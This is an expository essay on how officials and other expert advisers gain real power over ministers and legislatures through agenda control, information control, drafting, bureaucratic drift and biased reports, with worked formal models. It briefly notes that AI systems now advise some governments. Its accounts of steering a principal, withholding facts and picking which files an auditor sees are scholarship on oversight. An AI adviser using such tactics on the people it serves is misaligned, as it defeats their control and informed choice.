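# How expert advisers hold power over those who formally decide, and what changes when the advisers are AI systems

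## Formal authority and real power

People who hold office usually base their decisions on work that others have done for them. A minister, a legislature or a company board has the recognised right to say yes or no, while officials, outside experts and, now in a few governments, AI systems gather the facts, work out the options and draft the text. Scholars of bureaucracy have long asked how much of the decision remains with the person who signs, and they have settled terms for discussing it.

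The principal is the person or body with the formal right to decide, such as a minister, a parliament or an electorate. The adviser is whoever informs, prepares or carries out the principal's decision. Formal authority is the recognised right to make or overrule a decision, and real authority is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds that right. The economists Aghion and Tirole gave these terms their standard mathematical form in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) and credited the underlying idea to the German sociologist Max Weber.

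### One paper, three levers

A minister in London opens her evening box of papers and finds a three-page note from her officials, of the kind British officials call a submission. It sets out three options for the rules on storing farm slurry and recommends the middle one. Behind it is a letter to the farmers' union, ready for her signature. She reads the first page, ticks the recommendation and signs. The decision is an ordinary one, and nobody could dispute that it is hers.

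Whoever prepared the paper nevertheless had three kinds of power over the decision. They had agenda control, because they chose which options reached the minister and in what order. They controlled the information, and had an information monopoly if she had no other practical source for what she needed to know. They also wrote the draft from which any later amendment would have to start. Each kind of power can work without the others. A minister may see every sensible option but only one side's figures, or she may understand the question perfectly and still sign a letter that concedes more than she meant to. A principal ratifies a prepared decision when she approves it without really examining the alternatives.

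Official guidance makes it routine for officials to select what a minister considers. The Irish government's suggested format for a submission, published on gov.ie, has headings for the proposals the minister is to agree, the deadline for her decision and a list of the top options, so officials have made the selection before she reads anything. Even before that, officials may decide whether she gets a paper at all. In the Australian state of Victoria, a senior executive judges whether the minister needs briefing on a matter, according to the Victorian Public Sector Commission's guidance *Starting with a brief*.

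Officials can abuse a short options paper to steer a minister towards the choice they want. George Eustice, Britain's environment secretary in 2020, advises never accepting a paper with three options, "two of which don't make any sense at all", and one that officials want. His advice opens *Handling submissions as a special adviser*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. But *Submissions of authority* (Greenway, 2017), by the former civil servant Andrew Greenway, gives almost the same paper as an example of good practice. In it, officials tell the minister that there are three ways to change a regulation, that one is illegal and one idiotic, and that they suggest the remaining one. If the choice really is that narrow, the short paper serves her well. A minister can't distinguish the two cases from the paper alone, without knowing what the officials left out.

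The power advisers get from controlling information depends heavily on ministers' lack of time. One former special adviser told the Institute for Government of 30 to 50 submissions arriving in a day, and another of about 80 decisions a night, while the officials behind each paper have often worked on it for weeks or months. Greenway says no minister has ever read every word of every annex. Guidance at DWP, the British work and pensions department, told officials to give the cost of a "Do Nothing" option where appropriate, and to make sure that relevant evidence supported the recommendation or that the recommendation at least referred to it. Both instructions are sensible, but the second also means that the evidence in the file tends to support the option officials already favour.

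Officials draft much more than letters. *Working with Ministers* (2015), a handbook for British officials, has chapters on writing ministers' letters, their answers to Parliament and their speeches, so much of what a minister says in her own name began as an official's text. Greenway complains of having seen submissions go through months of comment inside a department without the minister knowing that any work was under way. The press office, the finance team, economists and statisticians may all have to sign a paper off. When it finally reached the minister, she could accept a delay or be "bounced into the pre-cooked recommendation". The rounds of comment also hold the department together. By the time the minister sees three options, her officials have usually finished arguing with one another, so she sees what they settled on but not the arguments they had.

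### Weber on the official and the ruler

Weber described the general relationship between expert advisers and those who formally decide in *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1921/22 (Sager and Rosser, *Weberian Bureaucracy*, 2021). He held that administration by trained officials is control "on the basis of knowledge". *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the English edition of the book's first part, distinguishes officials' technical training from the knowledge of facts and files they gain on the job. Outsiders can in principle acquire the same training, but the files belong to the office. Ministers and presidents are the only office-holders in a modern state who need no technical qualification, and Weber concluded that in the long run the permanent official will more often get his way than the cabinet minister above him.

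In his chapter on bureaucracy, Weber wrote that the political master faces the trained official as a "dilettante" faces an expert. He thought this was true whether the master was a hereditary king, an elected president, a parliament that can dismiss the government or a people with the right of referendum. Changing who holds formal authority does not by itself give the new holder the officials' knowledge.

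Weber also thought officials increase their advantage by keeping what they know secret. Diplomacy and military planning need some secrecy, but he saw the "official secret" spreading far beyond the fields that could justify it, which he attributed to officials' interest in power. He wrote that Prussia published only statistics that could not harm the bureaucracy's intentions, and that the Persian shah's treasury officials used a secret script for their budgets. He expected a bureaucracy to resist any attempt by parliament to get information through its own experts or through interest groups, because a poorly informed parliament would be weaker.

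Weber held that an absolute monarch is in some ways more helpless than a constitutional one, because he depends on his officials for everything he knows, while a constitutional monarch also learns from public criticism, which his officials have not selected for him. His example was Frederick the Great of Prussia, whose decrees abolishing serfdom had no effect because officials ignored them as the passing notions of an amateur.

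Weber thought that officials do not always prevail. He rejected the argument that being indispensable confers power, since slaves were indispensable to slave economies and had none. A ruler with many candidates for office can replace an uncooperative official, and an official without private wealth can seldom risk being dismissed. Business owners often know more about their own trade than regulators do, because they lose money when they get the facts wrong and government statisticians do not. Weber left open whether the power of officials was growing everywhere. He also observed that a chief is stronger than any single member of his staff but weaker than all of them together, and that they can make him powerless without ever agreeing to do so.

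Weber used many historical examples to illustrate his "ideal types", deliberately pure models that no real administration matches exactly. He did not count how often rulers got their way, so his sentence about the permanent official and the minister is best read as a hypothesis.

### How rulers tried to keep control

A ruler who depends on a single source of knowledge can try to reduce that dependence by having several. Weber traced a long series of such attempts. As government grew more technical, princes who had once consulted a few confidants set up standing councils of experts, who argued each matter in front of the ruler or in writing and voted on it. The ruler used the experts to check one another, so he wanted members who disagreed. Their disagreement widened the range of what he heard and let him play opposing interests off against each other. Frederick William I of Prussia almost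 never attended his ministers' meetings. He had them send him written papers, wrote his decisions in the margins, and consulted a small personal staff. Weber thought a council of specialists with purely advisory functions always strengthened the chief.

The Roman Senate, by contrast, gained power over the magistrates it advised. In its early days it probably only gave advice, and its resolutions included the phrase *si eis placeret* ("if it should please them"), which meant the magistrates were free to refuse. In time the phrase became something close to an order. Weber's explanation was that the Senate controlled the finances and that its members came from the same social class as the magistrates. So a council may protect a ruler who can play its members off against each other, but it may end up governing him if they share an interest and control a resource he needs.

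Councils weighed matters more thoroughly than a single official would, but they were slow, and in the larger ones personal responsibility almost vanished. As governments came to need quick and unambiguous decisions, single heads of department replaced the councils. For the Germany of his day, Weber looked for a counterweight outside the administration, first in a strong parliament on the English model and then, after the empire fell in 1918, in a president elected by the people.

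In Britain, ministers still have rival advisers in the form of special advisers, political appointees who work for the minister personally. According to the Institute for Government's *Special advisers*, 159 were in post in March 2026, compared with 34 to 38 at any one time under John Major in the 1990s. They read submissions before the minister does, point out omissions and can add options that officials left out. They have no statutory powers and may not manage public money. In some offices, though, they act as a second gatekeeper after officials, because no submission goes to the minister until a special adviser has approved it. Lord O'Neill, a former Treasury minister, complained that special advisers answer to hardly anyone except the secretary of state.

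Greenway describes a different kind of device, which reduces the need for a gatekeeper. The British energy department built a calculator that let ministers explore more than 20,000 combinations of choices about the country's future energy system, so officials no longer controlled the shortlist. However, someone still had to choose the calculator's assumptions.

### Telling influence from agreement

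All of this makes adviser power plausible, and plausibility is where much writing on the subject stops. The difficulty is that the most natural evidence, a high rate of accepted recommendations, proves very little. Suppose officials recommend option B and the minister signs option B. The file would look exactly the same in each of these situations:

| Situation | What officials preferred | What she would have chosen with no paper | What she would have chosen knowing all that they knew |
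|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | B | B | B |
| Anticipation | C | B | B |
| Good advice | B | A | B |
| Steering | B | A | A |
| Silence | B | B | A |

Only steering and silence are adviser power in the troubling sense, where the outcome departs from what an informed principal would want. With anticipation, the principal holds the power. The officials dropped C because they expected her to refuse it, and she never had to say so. The political scientist Carl Friedrich included a "rule of anticipated reactions" among his basic hypotheses about power in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). A former special adviser described the practice to the Institute for Government as "pattern matching", in which a paper resembles one from three months ago that the minister approved, so she will probably approve this one too.

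The last row of the table, silence, is the hardest to study. Comparing decisions made with and without advice would detect both good advice and steering, but could not tell them apart. It would miss silence, because the minister would have chosen B without advice too. The adviser did not tell her about a fact in the files that would have stopped her.

The same puzzle divided scholars of the American Congress. Many of them took the scarcity of oversight hearings, the cursory review of budgets and appointments, and legislators' ignorance of what agencies do as signs that agencies had escaped control. Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy*, disagreed. If an agency knows what its congressional committee will punish and avoids it, the committee has no reason to hold hearings, so a lack of hearings is consistent with both obedience and neglect. They then looked for predictions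 on which the two accounts differ. *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (Weingast and Moran, 1983) tested these predictions on the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency, and found substantial evidence of systematic congressional influence on its decisions. According to the reading notes in adambrown.info's *Moe*, the political scientist Terry Moe objected that theories of this kind assume control and then illustrate how it might work, which shows only that control is possible. Claims about the power of advisers are open to the same objection.

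Each kind of evidence fills in a different part of the table. Formal models show what a self-interested adviser could achieve under given rules, and so which traces to look for, but not how often advisers leave them. Case histories, with memoirs and opened archives, are the best source for what officials privately wanted and what they kept back, but they favour dramatic episodes that someone thought worth recording. Statistical and field studies can track what happens when the principal changes and the advisers stay, or the reverse. Tracing a text from first draft to final law measures how much of the adviser's wording survived, though the principal might have chosen the same wording herself. Laboratory experiments come closest to filling the missing columns, since the researcher knows what every participant wanted and decides by lot who gets advice, but the stakes are small and the participants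 do not hold office. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, proposes measuring the gap between documented and practised authority directly, using decision logs, network analysis and interviews, but has not yet tried the method on an organisation.

If someone has kept the records and the version of the model, a researcher can test what influences an AI adviser's recommendation in a way that isn't possible with a permanent secretary. The researcher can ask the same system the same question again, with different instructions or a different minister's known views, and see whether the recommendation changes.

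## Models of agenda control

An adviser who controls only which option reaches the principal can still move the decision a long way. The standard model comes from American towns and school districts, where a board or bureau puts one budget to a vote and residents can only accept or reject it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, called the proposer the "agenda setter". Residents can't insist on the budget they would like best, because nobody else may propose one.

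### Take it or leave it

Take a single voter whose preferred level of spending is v, and let q be the status quo point, the spending that follows if she refuses. Suppose for simplicity that a pound too much bothers her exactly as much as a pound too little, so that her loss from spending x is the distance |x − v|. She accepts any proposal at least as close to v as q is:

|x − v| ≤ |q − v|

If q is below v, she accepts anything between q and 2v − q. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes yes.) A setter who wants as much spending as possible therefore proposes the top of that range:

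x* = 2v − q

If the voter wants 100 and refusal leaves 40, a setter who wants as much as possible proposes 160 and gets it. Both outcomes are 60 away from what the voter wants, so all the gain from the agreement goes to the setter. A rival could have won her vote by proposing 130, and another could have beaten that with 110, until somebody proposed 100.

| Spending if she refuses | Highest budget she will approve |
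|---|---|
| 0 | 200 |
| 40 | 160 |
| 70 | 130 |
| 90 | 110 |
| 100 or more | No increase |

Each pound taken off the status quo budget adds a pound to the budget the voter will approve. A setter with modest aims does not use all of this power. A setter who wants only 120 proposes 120 when a refusal would leave the budget at 40, and one who wants 100 proposes what the voter would have chosen herself.

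Romer and Rosenthal proved a more general version, which drops symmetry and assumes only that each voter has one favourite level of spending and likes budgets less the further they lie from it in either direction. Anyone who prefers 160 to a fallback of 70 then also prefers 160 to a fallback of 40, so lowering the fallback can't lose the setter any votes. With many voters, the setter needs the votes of half of them, and the decisive voter isn't always the one in the middle.

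In their example, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. Building the new one means destroying the old one, and the residents vote on how much to spend. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one, provided the new one is worth building. In the model, the worse the old bridge is, the more money the residents approve. If it is bad enough, they approve more than any of them wants to spend.

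Residents may also do better when officials can levy some tax without asking them. In the table, a board that may spend 70 on its own authority gets 130 from the voter, while a board that must ask for every pound gets 200. Romer and Rosenthal therefore warned about "zero-base budgeting", a reform before Congress in 1976 that would have required agencies to justify federal programmes from zero every five years. Its supporters wanted to cut spending, but if nobody will let a programme fall to zero, the threat of zero strengthens the agency that writes the budget request.

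The model covers a single vote and assumes the setter knows exactly what the voters want. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) extends it to uncertain turnout and a sequence of elections. Rosenthal later wrote, in *The Setter Model*, that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test on Oregon's school budgets, and other researchers have since studied setters and voters in laboratory experiments.

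The voter in the model also knows what will happen if she refuses. The law fixes the status quo point, and the setter can neither change it nor misdescribe it. A minister usually learns what will happen if she does nothing from the officials who want her to act. Suppose she wants spending of 100 and refusal would leave it at 80, but officials tell her it would fall to 40. She would then approve as much as 160, which is 60 away from what she wants, although refusing would have left her only 20 away. With the true figure she would have approved at most 120. In the original model, the voter never does worse than if she had refused. A minister loses that protection when she relies on the setter to tell her what refusal would bring. Officials can also make refusal worse without lying, by sending the paper up the night before a deadline.

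Lupia (1992) modelled referendums in which poorly informed voters know more about the status quo than about the new proposal. This assumption is reasonable for people who already use the school or bridge in question, but less so for a minister reading about a scheme in a county where they don't live. Lupia's voters can also take cues from credible endorsements, which a minister can do only if someone outside the drafting team has seen the briefing paper.

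### The order of the votes

When a group decides by majority vote, an adviser may gain power by setting the order of the votes. A committee may prefer, by majority, option B to A, C to B, and A to C, even though each member's preferences are consistent. If the winner of each vote faces the next option, and members always vote for the one they prefer, the option introduced last wins.

Suppose three ministers are dividing 90 million pounds among their departments, and each cares only about his or her own department's share. The cabinet secretary puts a series of proposals to the vote, and each proposal that passes replaces the previous division.

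| Vote | Minister A | Minister B | Minister C | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | |
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 0 | A and B |
| 2 | 60 | 0 | 30 | A and C |
| 3 | 0 | 10 | 40 | B and C |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 0 | A and B |

Every proposal passes by two votes to one, yet after the fourth vote all three ministers have less than they started with. If the secretary had wanted to help C instead, the third proposal could have been 0, 10 and 80. It would have passed with the same two votes, and the meeting could have ended there.

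McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that such cycles are typical when a committee decides on two or more matters at once, such as how much to spend and where to spend it. A person who controls the agenda can then almost always lead the committee from any starting point to any outcome. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to very general preferences. It requires only that members' preferences be continuous and that no two members' preferences coincide, even locally. The reachable outcomes include some that are worse for everybody, as in the fourth vote above.

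On a single scale, such as the size of one budget, the cycles disappear if every member has one favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. The middle member's favourite then beats every other proposal, so the secretary gains nothing by reordering the votes. Even with several dimensions, moving a committee a long way is harder than McKelvey's theorem suggests. Feld, Grofman and Miller found that moving a committee towards the centre of its members' preferences is much easier than moving it away, and concluded that plausible agendas will probably end near the middle.

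The theorem also assumes that members vote for whichever option they prefer at each step, without looking ahead. If the ministers had seen the whole list, C would have noticed that the third proposal, which offers C 40, leads to the fourth, which offers C nothing. A and C would then have voted the third one down. Members can't look ahead in this way if the secretary reveals the proposals one at a time. They can protect themselves by insisting on seeing the full list before the first vote, or on the right to put their own proposals at the end.

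None of this works on a minister who decides alone and has consistent preferences. If she prefers B to A and C to B, she also prefers C to A, so no ordering of the papers can lead her from A to B to C and back to A. Cabinets, boards and legislatures are vulnerable to such cycles, and so is anyone who relies on them to check a single powerful adviser.

### Asking for a schedule

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter and the voter know the same things. In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen described a proposer with private information, a bureau that wants the largest possible budget and alone knows what its services cost. Miller and Moe's *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983) restates Niskanen's model and then criticizes it.

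Let Q be the amount of service the bureau provides. The legislature values it at B = aQ − bQ², so each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before. Providing it costs C = cQ + dQ². Niskanen's legislature reveals the most it would pay for each amount, and the bureau picks whichever combination gives it the largest budget that still covers its costs. Unless the budget peaks earlier, at Q = a/2b, the bureau expands until value and cost are equal:

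aQ − bQ² = cQ + dQ², which gives Q = (a − c)/(b + d)

The best amount for society, which maximizes the difference between value and cost, is Q = (a − c)/[2(b + d)], exactly half as much.

With a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1, the bureau provides 40 units for a budget of 2,400. The units are worth 2,400 to the legislature, so it gains nothing from the bureau. The best amount would have been 20 units, worth 1,600 and costing 800. Niskanen concluded that government by monopoly bureaus is too large, and recommended competition between suppliers and contracts with private firms.

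Miller and Moe thought the legislature in Niskanen's model behaved oddly, because it doesn't try to get a good deal and simply tells the bureau the most it would pay for each level of service. Niskanen explained this by saying that committees keen on a service put budgets to the full legislature as take-it-or-leave-it offers. The legislature then votes for any budget it likes slightly better than none, as in the setter model with a status quo of zero. Miller and Moe replied that, in that case, much of the blame belongs to the way the legislature organises itself.

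They then let the committee bargain. The committee pays a flat price per unit and can either reveal or conceal how much it would buy at each price. If it first reveals this, the bureau sets the price that brings in the most money. If it conceals it, the bureau must submit a schedule of how much it would supply at every price, and the committee chooses from that schedule.

| Arrangement | Units | Budget | Value to legislature | Legislature's net gain |
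|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau picks from the legislature's highest offers | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Committee reveals its demand first | 25 | 1,250 | 1,875 | 625 |
| Committee hides its demand and asks for a schedule | 20 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 |

The schedule works because a bureau that wants a big budget has no reason to lie in it. At any price p, the bureau gets the largest budget by promising as many units as p will cover, so it expands until its average cost, c + dQ, equals p. The schedule it submits is therefore its true average cost curve, even though it is free to submit anything. The committee can then read off the costs and pick the best amount without needing competition or a private contractor.

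A minister could do the equivalent by refusing a paper with one recommendation and asking what officials would deliver at several levels of spending, without revealing which she favours. Miller and Moe's proof doesn't guarantee her honest figures, because it assumes that the bureau wants only a large budget. If officials prefer money left over after the work is done, their best schedule overstates the cost, as a private monopolist's would, and in the example the committee buys about 13 units instead of 20. According to the student notes archived as Wikisum, Niskanen moved towards this view of officials in 1975, when he assumed that they maximise what is left of the budget after costs rather than the whole budget.

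The committee must also keep its valuation secret from the bureau. That is hard for a minister whose officials draft her speeches, answer her letters and have watched her make decisions for two years. Once they can guess that she'll pay 50 a unit, the second row of the table applies again. A schedule is a stronger check if another body estimates the cost of at least one line, because the officials then can't tell which of their figures she will be able to compare with an outside estimate.

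### Bureaucratic drift

In the models so far, the principal decides last. In practice, whoever carries out the decision can change the status quo from which any later decision starts. The political scientist Mathew McCubbins and the economists Roger Noll and Barry Weingast built a theory of this in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), and gave it a geometrical form two years later. Bureaucratic drift occurs when the body that carries out a policy moves it away from what the lawmakers enacted.

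In this example, policy lies on a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher number means stricter regulation. The president wants 30, the House of Representatives wants 50 and the Senate wants 60. Each prefers policies closer to the number it wants, and a new law needs the agreement of all three. The old law leaves policy at 10. They bargain and enact 45, which all three prefer to 10.

The agency that applies the law prefers a policy of 70 and moves policy to 60. Congress then considers a bill to lower it to 45. The House and the president support the bill, but the Senate rejects it because 60 is exactly the policy it prefers, so policy stays at 60. The president would never have signed a bill setting policy at 60, which is 30 away from his preferred point, while the old law was only 20 away. But he can't reverse the agency's move without a new law.

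Any policy between 30 and 60 is protected for the same reason. Moving it in either direction would make one of the three worse off, and each can block the change. Beyond 60 the agency loses this protection. If it went to 65, all three would gain from a correction, but the Senate would accept nothing below 55, so the corrected policy would lie between 55 and 60, not at the 45 they had agreed on. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989) pointed this out in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, using a two-dimensional version in which the protected policies fill the triangle between the three preferred points.

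If a single principal who wants 45 holds all the power and notices everything, the agency gains nothing by moving policy to 60, because she orders it back to 45. Expecting this, the agency applies 45 from the start. The drift described above arises because the power to correct policy is divided. Policy can also drift under a single principal if correcting it takes her effort. If reopening the matter bothers her as much as a policy 5 points off target, the agency can safely go to 50. If she never finds out, it can go all the way to 70. A minister with dozens of papers to read in an evening is a single principal, but she is unlikely to notice every change.

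McCubbins and colleagues acknowledged that their model covers a single round, while repeated dealings allow more complicated outcomes. It also omits Congress's power to override a veto. They noted too that the president can dismiss the heads of many agencies, which lets him respond without a new law. In the example, he could appoint someone who shares his views and moves policy down to 30, and Congress couldn't reverse that without his signature. McCubbins and colleagues therefore expected Congress to care more than presidents do about the procedures agencies must follow.

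They illustrated the theory with American air pollution law, where a court rather than an agency moved the policy. After Congress passed the Clean Air Act amendments of 1970, judges read into them a duty to prevent significant deterioration of air that was still clean. In this account, Congress could not then restore the original bargain, because members who disliked the new policy lacked the votes to undo it. In 1977 those members could only change the Environmental Protection Agency's procedures to guard against the next surprise.

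### Procedures, patrols and alarms

If lawmakers can't reliably correct drift afterwards, they have reason to prevent it. The simplest way is to write the exact policy into the law. McCubbins and colleagues noted that this fails where the right policy depends on specialised knowledge or changing facts. These are also the cases where principals most need advisers.

They can instead control how the agency decides. Some rules slow it down and make it act in public. Under the American procedure for formal rulemaking, an agency must announce that it is considering a change, invite comments, hold a hearing with cross-examination and publish the evidence for its conclusion. Lawmakers therefore hear of the plan while 45 is still in force, and the coalition that agreed on 45 can act before it splits. Congress can also attach conditions to spending bills that stop an agency from pursuing a particular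 case.

Other rules affect whose information counts. In American law the maker of a drug must prove it safe before selling it, while for most chemicals the regulator had to prove danger. Moving the burden of proof shifts influence between industry and its critics. An agency with money for its own research depends less on the groups it regulates. Lawmakers can also "stack the deck" by giving the groups they want to help a secure place in the process, so that the agency faces the same pressures the lawmakers faced when they passed the law. The evidence for this last idea is mixed. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Balla (1998) found that when the agency running Medicare reformed doctors' fees, it responded more to the doctors who expected to lose than to those the reform was meant to benefit.

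An adviser who supplies the information can comply with most of these procedures and still steer the decision. Officials who must publish evidence for their decision also compile that evidence, summarise the comments and choose which studies to commission. Cross-examination works better, because an opponent with different knowledge asks the questions. Shifting the burden of proof gives the adviser's power to another party, such as a drug company whose trials the regulator relies on.

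*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for legislators to catch agency drift once it has begun. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators or their staff look for violations by examining a sample of what agencies do. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups inspect decisions and complain, and they act when someone does. McCubbins and Schwartz argue that legislators prefer fire alarms because patrols take up their own time and mostly turn up things no voter minds. A Congress that holds few hearings may therefore be relying on citizens and interest groups to monitor agencies.

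How well a patrol works depends on how its files are chosen and what they contain. Suppose officials slant 10 decisions out of 1,000 and an auditor reads 50 files chosen at random. The auditor has about a 40 per cent chance of reading at least one slanted decision, which may be enough to deter officials who would lose their jobs if caught. If the officials choose the 50 files, they can reduce that chance to zero. The auditor also can't detect the slant, however many files they read, if the files omit the fact that would expose it. The patrol needs a record that the officials didn't write, such as raw data or the papers of another department.

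Alarms rely on people who know something the agency hasn't told legislators. A farmer who loses a permit knows it and can complain. Alarms therefore work best when an agency's drift visibly hurts an organised group, and poorly when the harm is spread thinly or comes from an option never being offered. Some people may also benefit from raising a false alarm, so legislators must judge whether to believe it, often with only the agency's account to check it against. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) described a divided literature. Some scholars assumed that experts would use their knowledge to mislead legislators, so that delegation amounted to abdication, and others assumed that oversight was enough to prevent this.

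Affected groups are even less able to raise an alarm about advice to a minister than about a published regulation. Farmers can read the slurry rules when they come out and protest against them, but they don't see the paper that led the minister to choose the middle option, or the option that officials removed before she read it.

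## Models of information control

Even when a minister is free to choose any option, officials can steer her if she relies on them to learn what each option would do. Economists have several models of this, which differ in what the adviser can do with the information. In some models, the adviser proposes a project or makes a claim that nobody can verify. In others, the adviser chooses which test to run or withholds a document.

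### Rubber-stamping

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and an adviser face several possible projects without knowing which are good. At least one is bad enough that an uninformed person would rather do nothing than pick blindly. The adviser investigates and learns everything about the projects with probability e. The principal also investigates and succeeds with probability E. If she succeeds, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the adviser proposes. If she fails and the adviser succeeds, she approves the adviser's proposal, because on average it is better than doing nothing and she has no basis for choosing another. The adviser then has real authority, although the principal could still refuse. If both fail, no project goes ahead.

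Let her favourite project be worth 1 to her, and let the adviser's favourite be worth α to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests align. If investigating costs her E²/2, her expected payoff is

E + (1 − E)eα − E²/2

and she does best by setting E = 1 − αe. With α = 0.8, a better-informed adviser changes her position as follows:

| | Adviser informed half the time (e = 0.5) | Adviser always informed (e = 1) |
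|---|---|---|
| She finds out for herself and decides | 60% | 20% |
| She approves the adviser's proposal | 20% | 80% |
| Nothing happens | 20% | 0% |
| Her payoff | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The decision-maker's payoff rises by about two-fifths, but the share of cases she decides on her own knowledge falls from three in five to one in five. She keeps all her formal rights but checks less, because checking is no longer worth the effort.

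This calculation holds the adviser's effort, e, fixed. In the full model the adviser also chooses how hard to work, and works harder when the principal investigates less, since an informed principal ignores the adviser's proposal. Suppose the adviser's favourite project is worth 1 to the adviser, and effort lowers the adviser's payoff by e²/2. In equilibrium the principal investigates everything, the adviser does nothing, and the principal's payoff is 0.50. Now suppose the principal's other work piles up, so that the same amount of investigating lowers her payoff by twice as much. Her investigations then succeed in only one case in six, while the adviser's succeed in five out of six. Her payoff rises to 0.69 because the adviser now works harder.

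Being busy does not always benefit a principal, because she also endorses more projects she would have rejected. But Aghion and Tirole showed that a principal who can choose how many subordinates to have always does best with more than she can comfortably supervise, because overload convinces them that she won't interfere. They noted that promising to spend the time on leisure would be even better for her if subordinates believed it.

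Urgency has a similar effect. If the principal can start investigating only when the proposal arrives, a nearer deadline makes her more likely to approve it with little or no investigation. Aghion and Tirole suggested that an adviser may therefore want to submit a project late if the principal would dislike it, though she might take the lateness as a warning. They did not model this.

They did model whether the adviser will share background knowledge that makes the decision-maker's own investigation easier. The adviser gains from her being well informed when nobody would otherwise have found a project, and loses when she uses what she learns to overrule the proposal. Let e be the probability that the adviser finds a project, and β the value to the adviser of her favourite project as a fraction of the value of the adviser's own favourite. The adviser shares the knowledge only when β is greater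 than e. With β at 0.8, an adviser who succeeds half the time wants to help her investigate, while one who always succeeds prefers to keep her uninformed. So an adviser can become less forthcoming by becoming more competent, even if its interests stay the same.

### Cheap talk

Ministers often have to choose an amount and ask officials for a figure they can't verify. Economists call a claim cheap talk when making it carries no direct penalty and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a biased adviser's cheap talk can convey only rough information, in effect which of a few ranges the truth falls in.

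Suppose a village needs a flood wall, and the right grant is equally likely to be anything from nothing to £1 million. Officials know the right figure and the minister doesn't. She wants to grant exactly that amount, while they always want £50,000 more. If she believed whatever figure they gave, they would add £50,000 to it. Once she expects this she subtracts £50,000, so they add £100,000, and the exact figures soon mean nothing. Broad categories can survive, because moving up a whole category would give officials more than they want. With this bias, at most three categories survive:

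| Right grant | What officials report | What she grants |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £133,000 | Small | £67,000 |
| £133,000 to £467,000 | Medium | £300,000 |
| Above £467,000 | Large | £733,000 |

At each boundary between ranges, officials must be indifferent between the two reports. If the right grant is £133,000, they want £183,000, which is £117,000 away from both the £67,000 the minister grants after a report of "small" and the £300,000 she grants after "medium". Below that boundary they prefer to report "small" and above it "medium", so she can believe them. This condition makes each range £200,000 wider than the one below it, four times the £50,000 bias, and a fourth range would not fit. The ranges are widest at the top because officials are tempted to exaggerate, so the minister learns least about the most expensive walls.

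She can hope for at most three categories. If she ignores everything officials say, they have no reason to say anything informative, and that situation is also stable. Kono and Kandori's *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that such ranges exist and replaces it with a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

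Officials also lose from her distrust. They know the right figure to the pound but can't get her to act on it, even though they disagree with her by only £50,000.

### Handing over the decision

The minister could let officials set the grant instead of asking for their advice. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a principal does better to hand the decision to a better-informed adviser than to listen and decide herself, as long as their conflict isn't too large relative to her uncertainty. In the flood wall example, suppose the minister's loss is the square of the error in millions of pounds. If she listens and decides herself, her average loss is 0.0159. If she hands over the decision, the grant is always £50,000 too high, so her loss is 0.0025, less than a sixth as much.

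The comparison changes with the officials' bias:

| Officials' bias | Categories they can convey | Loss from listening | Loss from handing over |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| £50,000 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| £100,000 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| £200,000 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| £300,000 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

In the last row, officials can tell her nothing useful, so she does best to grant £500,000 whatever they say. She does better to hand the decision over than to keep it until the officials' bias reaches about £289,000, which is larger than the bias at which their advice stops being useful to her.

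Dessein found that a principal who lets others decide but keeps a veto is usually worse off than one who delegates without a veto, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Suppose officials want £50,000 more than the right grant, and a minister's veto would leave the village with nothing. If they propose £60,000, she infers that the right grant is £10,000 and refuses, because zero is closer to £10,000 than £60,000 is. Officials foresee this and ask for £110,000, which they prefer to nothing. But they would also ask for £110,000 if the right grant were £60,000, so she can no longer tell from the proposal which amount is right.

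A minister who reliably approves whatever her officials propose has nearly handed them the decision, and in this model they have no reason to inflate their figures. If she instead cuts every request by £50,000, they learn to inflate them. Approving requests without examining them can therefore be a sensible response to officials whose bias is small, even though it looks like negligence from outside.

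Later models qualify Dessein's result. In *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, a minister hears from a junior official through a senior one. If their biases run in opposite directions, the senior's filtering can make the junior more truthful, and for some degrees of conflict the minister then does better to keep the decision than to delegate it. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, the expert also chooses what to find out. An expert who will make the decision learns only which action suits the expert, whereas one who must persuade somebody else may have reason to learn what is equally useful to both. This is a reason for the principal to keep the decision even when delegating it would avoid inflated figures.

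### Choosing the test

Advisers can also mislead without saying anything false. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants every defendant convicted and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and what to ask an expert witness, but must report the result honestly.

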